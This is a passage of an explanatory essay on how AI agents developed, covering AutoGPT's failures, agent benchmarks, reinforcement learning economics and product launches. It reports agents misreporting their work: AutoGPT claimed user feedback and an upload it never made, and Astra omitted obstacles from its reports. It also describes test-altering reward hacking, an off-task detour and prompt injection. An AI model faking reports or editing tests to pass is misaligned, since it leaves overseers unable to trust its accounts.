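4. AutoGPT runs the command, such as a web search, and stores the result in a memory outside the model.
5. It returns to the model for another step. As The New Atlantis' *Why I Fired My AI Agent* describes it, this continues until the agent completes the task, the user stops it, or the account runs out of money.

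This loop is close to the one Codex would run in 2026. The main differences were that BabyAGI kept a task list, which it rewrote after every step, and did not ask for permission.

### How it failed

AutoGPT took 45 minutes and dozens of steps to make the website. It produced three pages but invented most of the information about the company. The reviewer had told it that the company collected no data about its users, but the privacy policy listed personal data the company might collect.

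The more revealing failures were AutoGPT's reports of actions it never took. While writing a guide to Windows, it proposed testing the guide on a group of users, and the reviewer gave permission out of curiosity. About ten seconds later, the program reported that it had improved the guide in response to the users' feedback, although it had no way of contacting anyone. During the website task, it also wrote about uploading the files to a server and then about how well the upload had gone, although it had no password for the server and, as far as the reviewer knew, no upload function.

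In the online shop, "expected 45, got 40" came from a test whose result did not depend on how the model described it. AutoGPT had no such test for user feedback, so it relied on the model's own account of the action instead of a result. Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain*, written that spring, likewise noted that agents could invent a step and get stuck because they had little outside feedback.

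BabyAGI had trouble keeping to a plan. When a reviewer asked it for five Windows guides, it wrote one, then changed its whole task list and started again at number one, sometimes on a subject it had covered two steps earlier. It would have continued this way until the account ran out of funds.

The scaffold caused some of these faults. Rewriting the task list after every step makes it easy to lose track, and thezvi thought it would be easy to add a check for endless loops. He expected the programs to be much better within two weeks and all the tinkering to show quickly which problems needed only better scaffolding and which were hard for the model itself. Tom's Hardware put more of the blame on the models, whose ordinary mistakes the loop amplified, and predicted that agents would improve as the models did.

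Thousands of people could change the code, but months of tinkering produced no agent reliable enough for general work. That favours the reviewer's explanation. GPT-4's time horizon was only a few minutes, so a 45-minute run gave it many chances to go wrong. Later training fixed much of this problem, and programs with equally simple loops then became useful.

### A hundred thousand stars

AutoGPT passed 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub on 21 April 2023, less than a month after its release. Sequoia Capital pointed out that the programming language Go had fewer. BabyAGI had 12,000 stars.

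Starring a project on GitHub is free, so AutoGPT's stars measure interest rather than willingness to pay. Some of that interest was not serious. According to a comment on *On AutoGPT*, the most common trial task in the project's busy chat rooms was "make paperclips", a reference to a thought experiment in which an AI destroys the world by making them. When thezvi looked for useful results, he found a few people who liked AutoGPT for market research and "a surprising amount of dead silence" from everyone else.

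Price was not much of an obstacle, since the program was free and the model was cheap. Each request could cost less than a cent, and the reviewer at Tom's Hardware had received 18 dollars of free credit on one account. Sequoia Capital considered the cost per call low, although repeated loops could add up. Despite their enthusiasm, most people found no regular use for the program.

In October 2023, after public enthusiasm had largely faded, AutoGPT's company raised 12 million dollars in a round led by the venture firm Redpoint. The company later rebuilt AutoGPT as a platform where users connect blocks into a process, which is closer to a fixed workflow than to the original idea. Nakajima archived the original BabyAGI in 2024.

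### What the tests of 2023 measured

Enthusiasts and reviewers can both choose unrepresentative tasks. Two benchmarks from 2023 gave agents and people the same ones.

WebArena, which Zhou, Xu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University released in July 2023, consists of working copies of several kinds of website, including a shop, a forum and a service for managing code. An agent receives one of 812 instructions, such as finding an order or changing a setting, and a program checks whether it achieved the right result. The best agent, based on GPT-4, succeeded on 14.41 percent of the tasks, compared with 78.24 percent for people.

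GAIA, by Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues at Meta, Hugging Face and AutoGPT, followed in November. Its 466 questions have short, definite answers that take some work to find, for instance by combining the contents of a file with information from the web. People answered 92 percent correctly, compared with 15 percent for GPT-4 with plugins. The percentages below are for three levels of difficulty, which depend mostly on the number of steps and tools a question requires.

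| Level | GPT-4 alone | AutoGPT with GPT-4 | GPT-4 with plugins | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9.1 | 14.4 | 30.3 | 93.9 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 9.7 | 91.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 87.3 |

AutoGPT's loop helped a little with the easiest questions and not at all with the rest. Plugins helped more, but a person had picked suitable ones for each question, so that score partly reflects the person's choices. If a loop was what the model lacked, AutoGPT should have done far better than the same model without one.

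These gaps have since narrowed. In January 2025 OpenAI reported 58.1 percent on WebArena for the model behind Operator, and a month later it reported 67 percent on GAIA for Deep Research. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so even those scores are a poor guide to the best agents of 2026. Comparing GAIA scores across years also requires some caution, because GAIA's developers published the answers to 166 of its questions and later models may have been trained on them.

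### Who paid for the models

By 2023, strong commercial interest had not been enough to produce a reliable general agent, and almost nobody had an agent that worked well. Investors had put 415 million dollars into Adept, and OpenAI had signed up well-known companies for its plugins. Curiosity about AutoGPT is only weak evidence of demand.

Attempts to build agents didn't require a commercial motive either. Shameem, Friedman and Richards built agents out of interest, and academics helped to develop World of Bits and ReAct. But from 2020 on, the amateurs all depended on models that OpenAI sold access to, and ReAct's main results came from a model that Google had paid to train. An amateur could build a scaffold in an evening because a company had already spent millions of dollars on the model, which was harder to build.

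The failures of 2023 are therefore compatible with a commercial explanation of what came next, and Adept's account of its own end supports one. In June 2024 the company said that its original plan, to build both its own general models and an agent for businesses, would have required it to devote a lot of attention to raising money for the models. On that account, Adept had customers in mind and knew how to build an agent's loop, but a good enough model cost more than a well-funded start-up could easily raise.

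## How predictors were trained to act, and who paid for it

Adept's difficulty in funding its own models supports the commercial explanation if the money was needed to train models specifically to act, because somebody had to decide to pay for that training. But if models become able to act simply by getting better at predicting text, agents would have become possible whether or not anybody wanted them.

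### From prediction to imitation

Developers train a model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token. This stage produced GPT-3, but it does not teach a model to do what a user asks. GPT-3 sometimes continued a request with a list of similar requests, which is a plausible way for a web page containing that request to continue.

Instruction tuning trains a predictive model to do what users ask. In 2022 Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI paid people to write good answers to users' requests and to rank the model's own answers. They trained versions of GPT-3, called InstructGPT, on both. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest version, this extra training took less than 2 percent of the computation used for pretraining.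 Evidently, pretraining had given GPT-3 much more ability than users could get out of it, and a little training in following requests made that ability available.

Developers usually then train the model to imitate tool use. WebGPT learned to browse from people's demonstrations. Toolformer, which Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues at Meta presented in 2023, needed only a handful of examples. The model proposed places in ordinary text to insert a call to a calculator, a search engine or another tool. The researchers kept the calls whose results made the following words easier to predict, and trained the model on the text containing those calls. For instance, if a sentence says that 10 percent off 50 leaves 45, a calculator's answer makes "45" easier to predict.

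Toolformer is about as close as research has come to getting a model to act through prediction alone. With 6.7 billion parameters, it solved 40 percent of one set of arithmetic word problems, while GPT-3, at 26 times the size, solved 14 percent. But the smallest versions of Toolformer gained almost nothing from tools. Even the full-size model was not an agent, because it could not use one tool's result to choose the next tool.

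According to *Environments as Scaffold* (2026), developers still typically train a model to imitate recorded examples before they begin reinforcement learning. This stage is fairly cheap because the model can learn from a single good recording. But the recordings mostly show work that went well, so the model sees little of what to do after making a mistake.

### Learning from whole attempts

In reinforcement learning a grader scores the model's own attempts, and the usual method of adjusting the model to the scores is the policy gradient. Suppose that in one attempt the model took actions a₁, …, aₙ, having seen the history hₜ before each action aₜ. Training then changes the model's parameters θ in proportion to

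A · Σₜ ∇θ log p(aₜ | hₜ),

where ∇θ log p is the direction in which the parameters must move to make the action more likely. Pretraining also raises log-probabilities, but those of words that people wrote. Here the model wrote the actions, and the number A, the advantage, determines whether each becomes more or less likely, and by how much.

The advantage measures how much better an attempt went than expected. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, estimates it by having the model try the same task several times. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are.

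Suppose the model makes four attempts to repair the online shop's discount, and the tests pass once. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the successful attempt scores 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and each failed attempt scores −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finds "amount" in the settings file, changes it and runs the tests | 1 | +1.73 |
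| Rewrites the discount function, which was correct | 0 | −0.58 |
| Reads unrelated files until it runs out of steps | 0 | −0.58 |
| Reports success without changing anything | 0 | −0.58 |

Training makes opening the settings file more likely, along with every other action in the successful attempt, useful or not. Over many groups, useless actions turn up in failures about as often as in successes, so their effects roughly cancel. This takes a great many attempts when a task has hundreds of steps and one reward at the end. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives this as the reason dividing credit between decisions matters so much for agents, and proposes a method that assigns credit to complete turns as well as to single tokens.

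The method can also reinforce cheating. An attempt that changed the test to expect 40 instead of 45 would earn the full reward if the grader ran the altered test. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter, who consistently said that the most important quality of a training task was that it resisted such tricks. One founder said this takes "many many iterations".

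If all four attempts had failed, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that a model already completes at least 2 or 3 percent of the time. Pretraining and imitation have to produce these rare successes before reinforcement learning can make them more common.

### What o1, DeepSeek-R1 and o3 gained

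When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it said that reinforcement learning had taught the model to reason at length, notice its mistakes and try another approach when one failed. On AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American school students, GPT-4o solved 12 percent of that year's problems and o1 solved 74 percent. The o1 preview in ChatGPT could not search the web or run code, so it was still a predictive model. But an agent also has to notice its mistakes and change course when a test fails.

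OpenAI published few details of the training. DeepSeek described its own training in January 2025, including an experiment that isolates the effect of reinforcement learning quite well. DeepSeek took a model that had only been through pretraining, skipped instruction tuning and imitation, and rewarded correct answers in the required format. The model, called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 71 percent on the same AIME problems. It began to write longer solutions and go back over earlier steps, although nobody had shown it how. DeepSeek later put the computing cost of the finished model, R1, at about $294,000, compared with around $5.6 million for the model it started from. Neither figure covers salaries or failed experiments.

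R1 improved on V3, DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, much more in reasoning than in acting as an agent. It scored 80 percent on AIME, compared with V3's 39, but only 49 percent on SWE-bench Verified, compared with V3's 42. It was also worse than V3 at making tool calls. DeepSeek explained that software tasks took so long to evaluate that it had done little reinforcement learning on them.

With o3, released in April 2025, OpenAI also trained the model to act, using reinforcement learning to teach it when and how to use its tools. The company reported using ten times as much training computation as it had for o1. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 scored 69 percent, compared with 49 percent for o1.

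### Larger models or better training

o3 had more of everything than its predecessor, so its score alone cannot show which ingredient mattered. A more useful comparison appeared in February 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model so far, without training it to reason as o1 does. The launch figures placed it beside GPT-4o and o3-mini, a small model with that training. OpenAI charged developers 34 times as much for GPT-4.5's output as for o3-mini's, which gives a rough idea of the difference in size.

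| Test (percent) | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge in many languages (MMMLU) | 81.5 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| Fixing bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |
| Paid freelance programming jobs (SWE-Lancer Diamond) | 23.3 | 32.6 | 10.8 |

On bug fixing, the small model with reasoning training beat the large one by 23 points, despite slightly weaker general knowledge. On the freelance jobs, it came last. These are OpenAI's own best results, and a more basic scaffold might lower some of them. They still count against both simple accounts, because general knowledge did not predict success at bug fixing, and reasoning training did not make up for the model's smaller size on the messier freelance jobs.

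Tests of web research further separate the effects of browsing, reasoning and training. In April 2025 OpenAI published BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online but easy to check. GPT-4o answered 0.6 percent correctly from memory and 1.9 percent when it could browse. o1, which could not browse, answered 9.9 percent. Deep Research, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to browse and reason together, answered 51.5 percent. Neither browsing nor reasoning helped much alone. Deep Research's score somewhat overstates the benefit of training a model to combine them, because OpenAI had included data meant to teach it to answer this kind of question.

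Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, write in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series were all built on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of OpenAI's progress came only from training after pretraining. OpenAI does not publish such details. If the claim is right, this later training also produced the whole rise in METR's time horizon from o3 to GPT-5.

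Google is the counterexample in their own account. They estimate that it spent less than 5 percent as much computation on the later training of Gemini 2.5 Pro as on its pretraining, yet Google reported a score of 63.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified in March 2025, not far below o3's. A very good predictor apparently needs only modest further training to become a decent coding agent, though 5 percent of one of the largest pretraining runs in the world is still a lot of computation.

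### What training on long tasks changes

Most of these comparisons involve companies that keep their methods secret. Academic researchers work with smaller models, but they can compare the same model before and after training.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, did this with Qwen3-4B, an open four-billion-parameter model. They put both versions in the same situations partway through a task, drew 16 actions from each and scored them. One task was a programming exercise, which unit tests could score at every step. The other was FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into a hole, where they could calculate the exact value of every move.

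| | Programming | FrozenLake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Situations in which the trained version chose better | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| The same, just after an inserted mistake | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Tasks finished after a mistake, original version | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Tasks finished after a mistake, trained version | 38.5% | 51.3% |

The training improved recovery from mistakes but made single steps slightly worse on average. A company could therefore use it to lengthen a model's time horizon even if the model got no better at predicting the next action.

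Zhu and colleagues also checked whether the trained version did anything that was unlikely under the original model. On command-line tasks, the original model gave the trained version's single actions nearly as high a probability as its own. But the trained version gave its successful runs as a whole a far higher probability than the original did. So the original model could already produce the individual steps after its earlier training, but it would seldom have strung them together.

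In earlier work on problems with a single answer, a model without reinforcement learning solved about as many problems as one with it, given enough attempts. This suggests that the training makes models more reliable rather than giving them new abilities. On tasks with several turns, however, Zhu and colleagues found that the trained model stayed ahead no matter how many attempts both models had. Its advantage shrank when they allowed only a few turns per attempt, and disappeared on some tasks, because recovering from mistakes takes turns. The model they tested is tiny by 2026 standards, and leading models may gain from the training in other ways.

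Useful results can also come from outside the leading laboratories. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks* (Cheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at the American bank Capital One trained a model on simulated customer service for a shop. Its average reward on a separate set of tasks rose from 0.25 to 0.44 in one preliminary run. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes training models to plan trips within a budget and other constraints. Training worked best with about 1,000 tasks of mixed difficulty. Smaller models needed rewards that changed in stages during training, whereas larger ones learned efficiently from a simpler scheme, so a better starting model made the training easier to design.

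### The market for things to practise on

Pretraining could draw on the whole internet, but nobody had a comparable supply of tasks with graders. A laboratory has to build or buy a training environment, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program for the model to work in, together with tasks and a way to score the results.

According to Barber and Denain, the technology publication The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. The report does not establish how much Anthropic actually spent, but the prices Barber and Denain collected make such a sum conceivable. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of the office chat program Slack costs around $300,000. Single tasks mostly cost between $200 and $2,000, and a laboratory that wants to keep an environment from its rivals pays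 four to five times as much. At those prices, the thousand tasks that worked best for Wu and colleagues would cost between $200,000 and $2 million, for one kind of work.

Running the attempts costs even more. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that each task requires about 2,400 dollars of computation over its lifetime. This assumes five uses of the task at 480 dollars each, with 64 attempts per use and 500,000 tokens per attempt, at 15 dollars per million tokens. With 16 attempts per use, the total would be 600 dollars. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in showing that a cheap task is a false economy, and a laboratory that owns its computing capacity may pay less than 15 dollars per million tokens.

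A new industry has formed to meet the demand. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 suppliers by January 2026, most with fewer than 20 employees. They report that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites to train ChatGPT Agent. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) describes a firm that builds environments for financial work. Its chief executive says that its customers include four of the five leading American laboratories with closed models, and that its annualized revenue is in the tens of millions of dollars. He estimates that the environments must double in complexity every six to eight months to remain useful, because the models keep improving.

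Larger suppliers have moved in the same direction. Kantrowitz's *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (2026) reports that more than half of Scale AI's training work involved reinforcement learning by February 2026, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Mercor, which hires doctors, lawyers and other professionals to write and grade tasks, claimed annualized revenue of $2 billion in 2026, though Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* reports that 60 to 70 percent of its billings go to the contractors. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) says investors valued the company at $20 billion in November.

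Investors in the suppliers paid part of these costs, so the laboratories' customers did not have to cover them all. Kourabi and Patel say Anthropic is often a new supplier's first customer. They think it wants many suppliers so that prices fall, and add that a lively market attracts investors who subsidise the costs further. Palazzolo's *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* reports a valuation of 750 million dollars for Fleet, a two-year-old company that sells copies of programs such as Salesforce and Excel.

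Environments are nevertheless a small part of the total cost. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's figure covers serving customers as well as training, so it does not isolate spending on agents.

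Investors paid for the early agents, and only later could customers pay for much of the next round of agents. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was well above its spending on AI infrastructure, which had nearly quadrupled in a year to almost 9 billion dollars, according to a report on its draft prospectus relayed in The Straits Times' *Anthropic logged net loss of over US$80 billion* (2026). The same figures imply that a year earlier, in the months when Claude Code first went on sale, infrastructure spending was about twice revenue.

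Competition also increased spending on agents. Investor.bg's *Какво се крие зад финансите на OpenAI и Anthropic преди предстоящите IPO-та*, a Bulgarian summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, says that a new version of Claude Code surprised OpenAI in the autumn of 2025. OpenAI has since put more resources into Codex and given priority to business sales. This is a rare documented case of a laboratory redirecting its spending because of a competitor's agent, but it happened too late to explain why either company started building agents.

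Chinese laboratories provide some evidence on whether buying environments made a difference. Kourabi and Patel believe that bought environments played a huge part in improving two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* estimates that American suppliers sell Chinese laboratories roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data, including some environments. Neither source compares a laboratory that bought environments with a similar one that did not, so the size of the effect is still uncertain.

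The limits of the training are better evidence that laboratories paid to develop the ability to act one kind of task at a time. Chetan Rane, who runs Scale AI's work on environments, told Kantrowitz that models apply some of what they learn to new kinds of task, but with "fundamental limitations". He sees laboratories diverging as some concentrate on coding and others on business software or consumers. If the ability to act were a by-product of prediction, models with similar pretraining should be good at similar tasks.

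### Why coding came first

Coding tasks are easy to check, coding agents sell, and coding agents speed up the laboratories' own research. Because all three explanations apply to coding, choosing between them requires looking at other kinds of work to which only some apply.

Programmers have spent decades recording bugs and their fixes in a form that suits this training. When they fix a bug on GitHub, they often add a test that fails before the fix and passes after it. Kourabi and Patel describe how SWE-rebench, a public project, turned these records into training tasks. It began with 450,000 proposed changes, kept those that met its criteria, had a language model work out how to install each program, and ran the tests with and without the fix. About 5 percent of the changes, or 21,336, became usable tasks. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train V3.2. No such archive exists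 for expense reports, so training a model to handle them requires someone to build the software, invent the reports and write the grader.

Mathematics is at least as easy to check as coding and has a much smaller market. Barber and Denain's interviewees recall that the two came first together, which suggests that ease of checking, rather than market size, was the reason for starting with them. One interviewee thought that demand for mathematics might now be shrinking, while coding remained a major source of business. Coding's larger market could explain the difference, but so could the weaker transfer of mathematical skill to other work, which another founder mentioned.

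Office work is the opposite case, because it has a large market but its results are hard to check. Halluminate tested seven leading models on 88 due diligence tasks based on real transactions. In August 2026, the best average score was 51 percent. Agents left out required changes or relied on instructions that later emails had replaced. The market for office work existed before language models, but the labs turned to it seriously only after coding, so buyers' willingness to pay was evidently not enough to make it the first priority.

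The many games in Universe could be scored automatically and gave agents plenty of practice in 2016, but they did not lead to a product. Automatic scoring therefore does not explain why companies spent as much on coding as they did. One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories concentrate on what is valuable and can be quantified, and expected office work to "explode" for that reason.

The laboratories' wish to automate their own research is the hardest explanation to test, because a laboratory's engineers and its customers use the same coding agent. Kourabi and Patel say that all the laboratories are pursuing automated AI research, and that Google's purchases centre on coding and computer use, particularly machine-learning tasks. Barber and Denain add that laboratories build some environments themselves, partly to keep their priorities secret and partly because they know AI research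 better than any supplier. The purchases outsiders can see therefore probably understate this motive. But the wish to automate research cannot explain the early emphasis on contest mathematics, and a company that cared only about its own research would have little reason to buy copies of food-delivery sites.

Checkability best fits the order of events, since the early developments all involved work whose results could be checked. Market demand better fits the scale of the spending. This resembles the pattern in older studies of invention, where knowledge determined when something was invented and buyers influenced how it was used. But the AI companies could also pay to make new kinds of work checkable.

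### What this does to the benchmark curves

If expected revenue paid for the training behind capability gains such as those METR measured, the commercial explanation also predicts those gains. They therefore cannot show that the models would have improved as quickly if no one had expected to sell agents.

Capability gains and commercial incentives are sometimes directly linked. Halluminate tests models to find where they fail on financial work, builds environments that target those failures, and sells the environments to the laboratories that make the models. If scores on its benchmark rose, that would be evidence both that models had become more capable and that laboratories had bought its environments.

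The reply is that money spent on agents before pretraining matured bought very little, and the arithmetic of reinforcement learning supports this. The model learns from a group of attempts only if at least one succeeds and at least one fails. With a success rate of p and 64 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)⁶⁴. The last column below divides Mechanize's figure of $480 per group by that chance.

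| Success rate per attempt | Groups with at least one success | Cost per useful group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 75,000 dollars |
| 0.1% | 6% | 7,700 dollars |
| 2% | 73% | 660 dollars |
| 10% | 99.9% | 480 dollars |

If a better pretrained model raises the success rate from 0.01 to 2 percent, the same training budget produces more than a hundred times as many successful attempts. No realistic budget would have been large enough to train an agent that clicked at random in Universe.

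DeepSeek reports that it applied similar reinforcement learning to a smaller pretrained model, with 32 billion parameters, which scored 47 percent on AIME, compared with 71 percent for R1-Zero. The method was much the same, so most of the difference probably came from the starting model. The smaller model scored 72.6 percent when DeepSeek instead trained it to imitate R1's solutions, with no reinforcement learning of its own. Once a company has paid to discover how to do something, others can copy it for much less, so each laboratory has a reason to let a rival go first. The leading laboratories spent heavily anyway, which suggests that they valued being early.

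The money spent on pretraining can also count as evidence for the commercial explanation. Microsoft and ChatGPT's subscribers both helped pay for better predictors. But this money went into general models, and most of the people who provided it were not paying for agents. Their money would have made agents cheaper to train even if every investor had expected only a better chatbot.

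## What companies decided to release and to withhold

Spending on training doesn't clearly show a company's motive, because the same model can serve research and sales. Release decisions are more informative. A company with a working agent must choose whether to launch it now or wait, and it usually explains its choice in public. These explanations also serve as advertising, so they are most credible when they go against the company's commercial interests, as when it delays a launch or admits something that could put customers off.

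Anthropic and OpenAI launched their first computer-using agents while these still failed most of the tasks in a standard test. In 2026 both companies held back parts of their work on far more capable systems. Capability alone therefore did not determine when agents appeared.

### Seven launches

| Launch | Developer's stated reason | Main warning | Score on the day | Nearest rival launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
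| Computer use for Claude (beta), 22 October 2024 | Get early feedback; find safety problems while models are less dangerous | Slow and error-prone; start with low-risk tasks | OSWorld: 14.9%, or 22.0% with more steps | Gemini 2.0's first agents, December 2024 |
| Operator (preview), 23 January 2025 | Learn from a small group of users | Has trouble with slideshows and calendars | OSWorld: 38.1% | Gemini 2.0's first agents, December 2024 |
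| Claude Code (preview), 24 February 2025 | Learn how programmers use Claude | Tool calls need to become more reliable | SWE-bench Verified: 62.3% | Deep Research, 2 February 2025 |
| ChatGPT agent, 17 July 2025 | Combine Operator's browsing with Deep Research's analysis | Experimental; unsuitable for high-stakes tasks | BrowseComp: 68.9% | Perplexity's Comet browser, 9 July 2025 |
| Computer use in Claude Code, March 2026 | Finish tasks in programs that Claude cannot reach directly | Slower and more error-prone than direct connections | OSWorld-Verified: 72.5% (announced in February) | GPT-5.4, March 2026 |
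| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Make advanced AI broadly available, with safeguards that OpenAI considers sufficient | Safety checks may interrupt legitimate work | OSWorld 2.0: 72.6% (partial credit) | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November 2026 | Better professional work at lower cost | More likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports | AA-AnalystAgent: 62.5% | Claude Fable 5.2, already on sale |

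The companies' stated reasons for releasing agents changed over these two years. In *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), Anthropic called computer use experimental and said it was releasing it early to get feedback from developers. In *Introducing Operator* (2025), OpenAI also hoped to learn quickly from a limited audience. By November 2026, OpenAI was competing on price. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it told customers they would get better results on demanding tasks while paying for fewer tokens.

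According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI cut Astra's standard prices for developers by 20 percent. It also claimed that Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5 percent of Fable's estimated cost per task. The comparison is slightly uneven because Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, while the leaderboard excluded nine from Fable's score on which a fallback model had taken over.

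A company that advertises an agent's cost per task expects customers to largely assume that the agent will succeed. No company could have sold the agents of 2024 that way, because customers could not yet make that assumption.

### What OSWorld measures

OSWorld, which academic researchers published in 2024, tests whether a model can use an ordinary computer. It has 369 tasks involving browsers, files and office programs, or 361 excluding those that need Google Drive, according to gentic.news' *Claude Computer Use Preview*. In one task, the agent must download the lecture slides for the remaining weeks of a programming course into an open folder without changing the file names. The agent receives screenshots and returns mouse and keyboard actions. A script checks whether the computer is in the right state at the end.

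Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* explains that Claude counts how many pixels to move the cursor across and down to reach a button. Claude's view of the screen is limited to a series of still images, so it can miss a notification that appears only briefly. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* gives a human task completion rate of 72.36 percent for comparison.

Scores also depend on how many actions the agent may take. Claude's score rose from 14.9 percent to 22.0 percent when Anthropic allowed it more steps. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) reports the same effect for the model behind Operator and compares that model's 38.1 percent with Claude's 22.0 percent, an improvement of about 16 points in the three months between the launches. The improvement would have been about 23 points if OpenAI had used Claude's lower score.

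OSWorld's developers later repaired faulty tasks and checking scripts and called the result OSWorld-Verified. CalcSnippets' *Claude's Computer Use Jump to 72.5 Percent on OSWorld* (2026) relays Anthropic's claim that its Sonnet models' scores rose from under 15 percent to 72.5 percent. The first score comes from the original test and the second from the repaired one, so the repairs may account for some of the rise. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 about a week later. FoxxeLabs' *GPT-5.4 Becomes First AI to Surpass Human Computer Control Performance* (2026) compared the model's score of 75.0 percent with a human score from the original test, but people might also have done better on the repaired tasks.

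GPT-6 Astra's 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0 is close to the human score on the first version only by coincidence, because the two are different tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score that gives partial credit and covers only the tasks that work without an internet connection. An agent that met seven of ten requirements on every task would score 70 percent with partial credit, but zero on a test that accepts only finished tasks.

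Comparisons within OSWorld 2.0 are safer. On the same subset, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, scored 65.7 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2 percent. OpenAI estimated that Astra needed roughly 40 minutes per task and Sol roughly 75. Readers still need to check the settings, because Anthropic used modified tasks and grading for Claude Fable 5.1, and OpenAI's table has no score for that model.

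### Launching an agent that usually fails

Anthropic released its computer use feature when Claude failed about 85 percent of OSWorld's tasks. While staff were recording launch demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost the footage. In another session, it abandoned a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park. Sherwood News' *Anthropic's new Claude AI can control your computer* criticised the company for releasing the tool before fully understanding how people could misuse it.

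One explanation is that companies were hurrying to market. ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks* (2025) describes a rush of announcements at the end of 2024, with an experimental agent from Anthropic, a limited release from Google and a public preview from Microsoft. OpenAI had said it would not release its agent until 2025, the year Sam Altman promised agents "will work", and it launched Operator in the fourth week of January.

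Anthropic and OpenAI were also courting businesses, sometimes the same ones. DoorDash, the food-delivery company, was among the first firms to try Claude's computer use and was one of OpenAI's partners for Operator three months later. OpenAI told businesses that agents could lead a larger share of visitors to their sites to buy something.

The success rates were too low for either agent to bring in much money immediately. With the costs used earlier for delegating a 100-dollar task, an agent has to succeed 43 percent of the time to save a customer money, or 20 percent if its mistakes cost nothing to undo. Claude's scores were at best slightly above 20 percent and Operator's was 38.1 percent, so neither agent reached 43 percent.

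An average success rate doesn't show which tasks an agent is already useful for. OpenAI published Operator's results on a handful of sample requests. Operator created a shopping list correctly in all ten attempts but found a suitable townhouse in only three. It found a concert hall in eight of ten attempts when the request included detailed hints about the website, and in three of ten without them. With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 percent, so chance could explain part of the hints' apparent effect.

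These published failures and the limited access both support the other explanation, that the companies launched previews to learn from use. Anthropic offered computer use to developers, who had to build their own software around it, and OpenAI offered Operator only to American subscribers to its most expensive personal plan. A company trying to maximise early sales would have given more people access and published fewer failures.

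Anthropic also gave a safety reason for releasing computer use. It argued that the feature mainly lets a model apply skills it already has, and becomes more dangerous as those skills improve. Because it judged that Claude still needed only the second of its safety levels, it expected problems to do less harm than if it waited and first gave a much more capable model control of a computer. One problem its safety staff had identified was prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document for the agent to follow. Willison quotes Anthropic's advice to developers, which included running Claude on an isolated virtual computer, restricting its access to sensitive data and having a person supervise sensitive tasks.

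This is a good reason to test computer use early, but a weaker reason to launch it publicly, since Anthropic could have hired testers. Anthropic's best reply would be that a few hired testers cannot match the variety of websites and attacks that thousands of developers will encounter. But a launch also lets a company tell investors and business customers that it has an agent, and Anthropic advertised Claude as the first leading model to offer computer use in a public beta.

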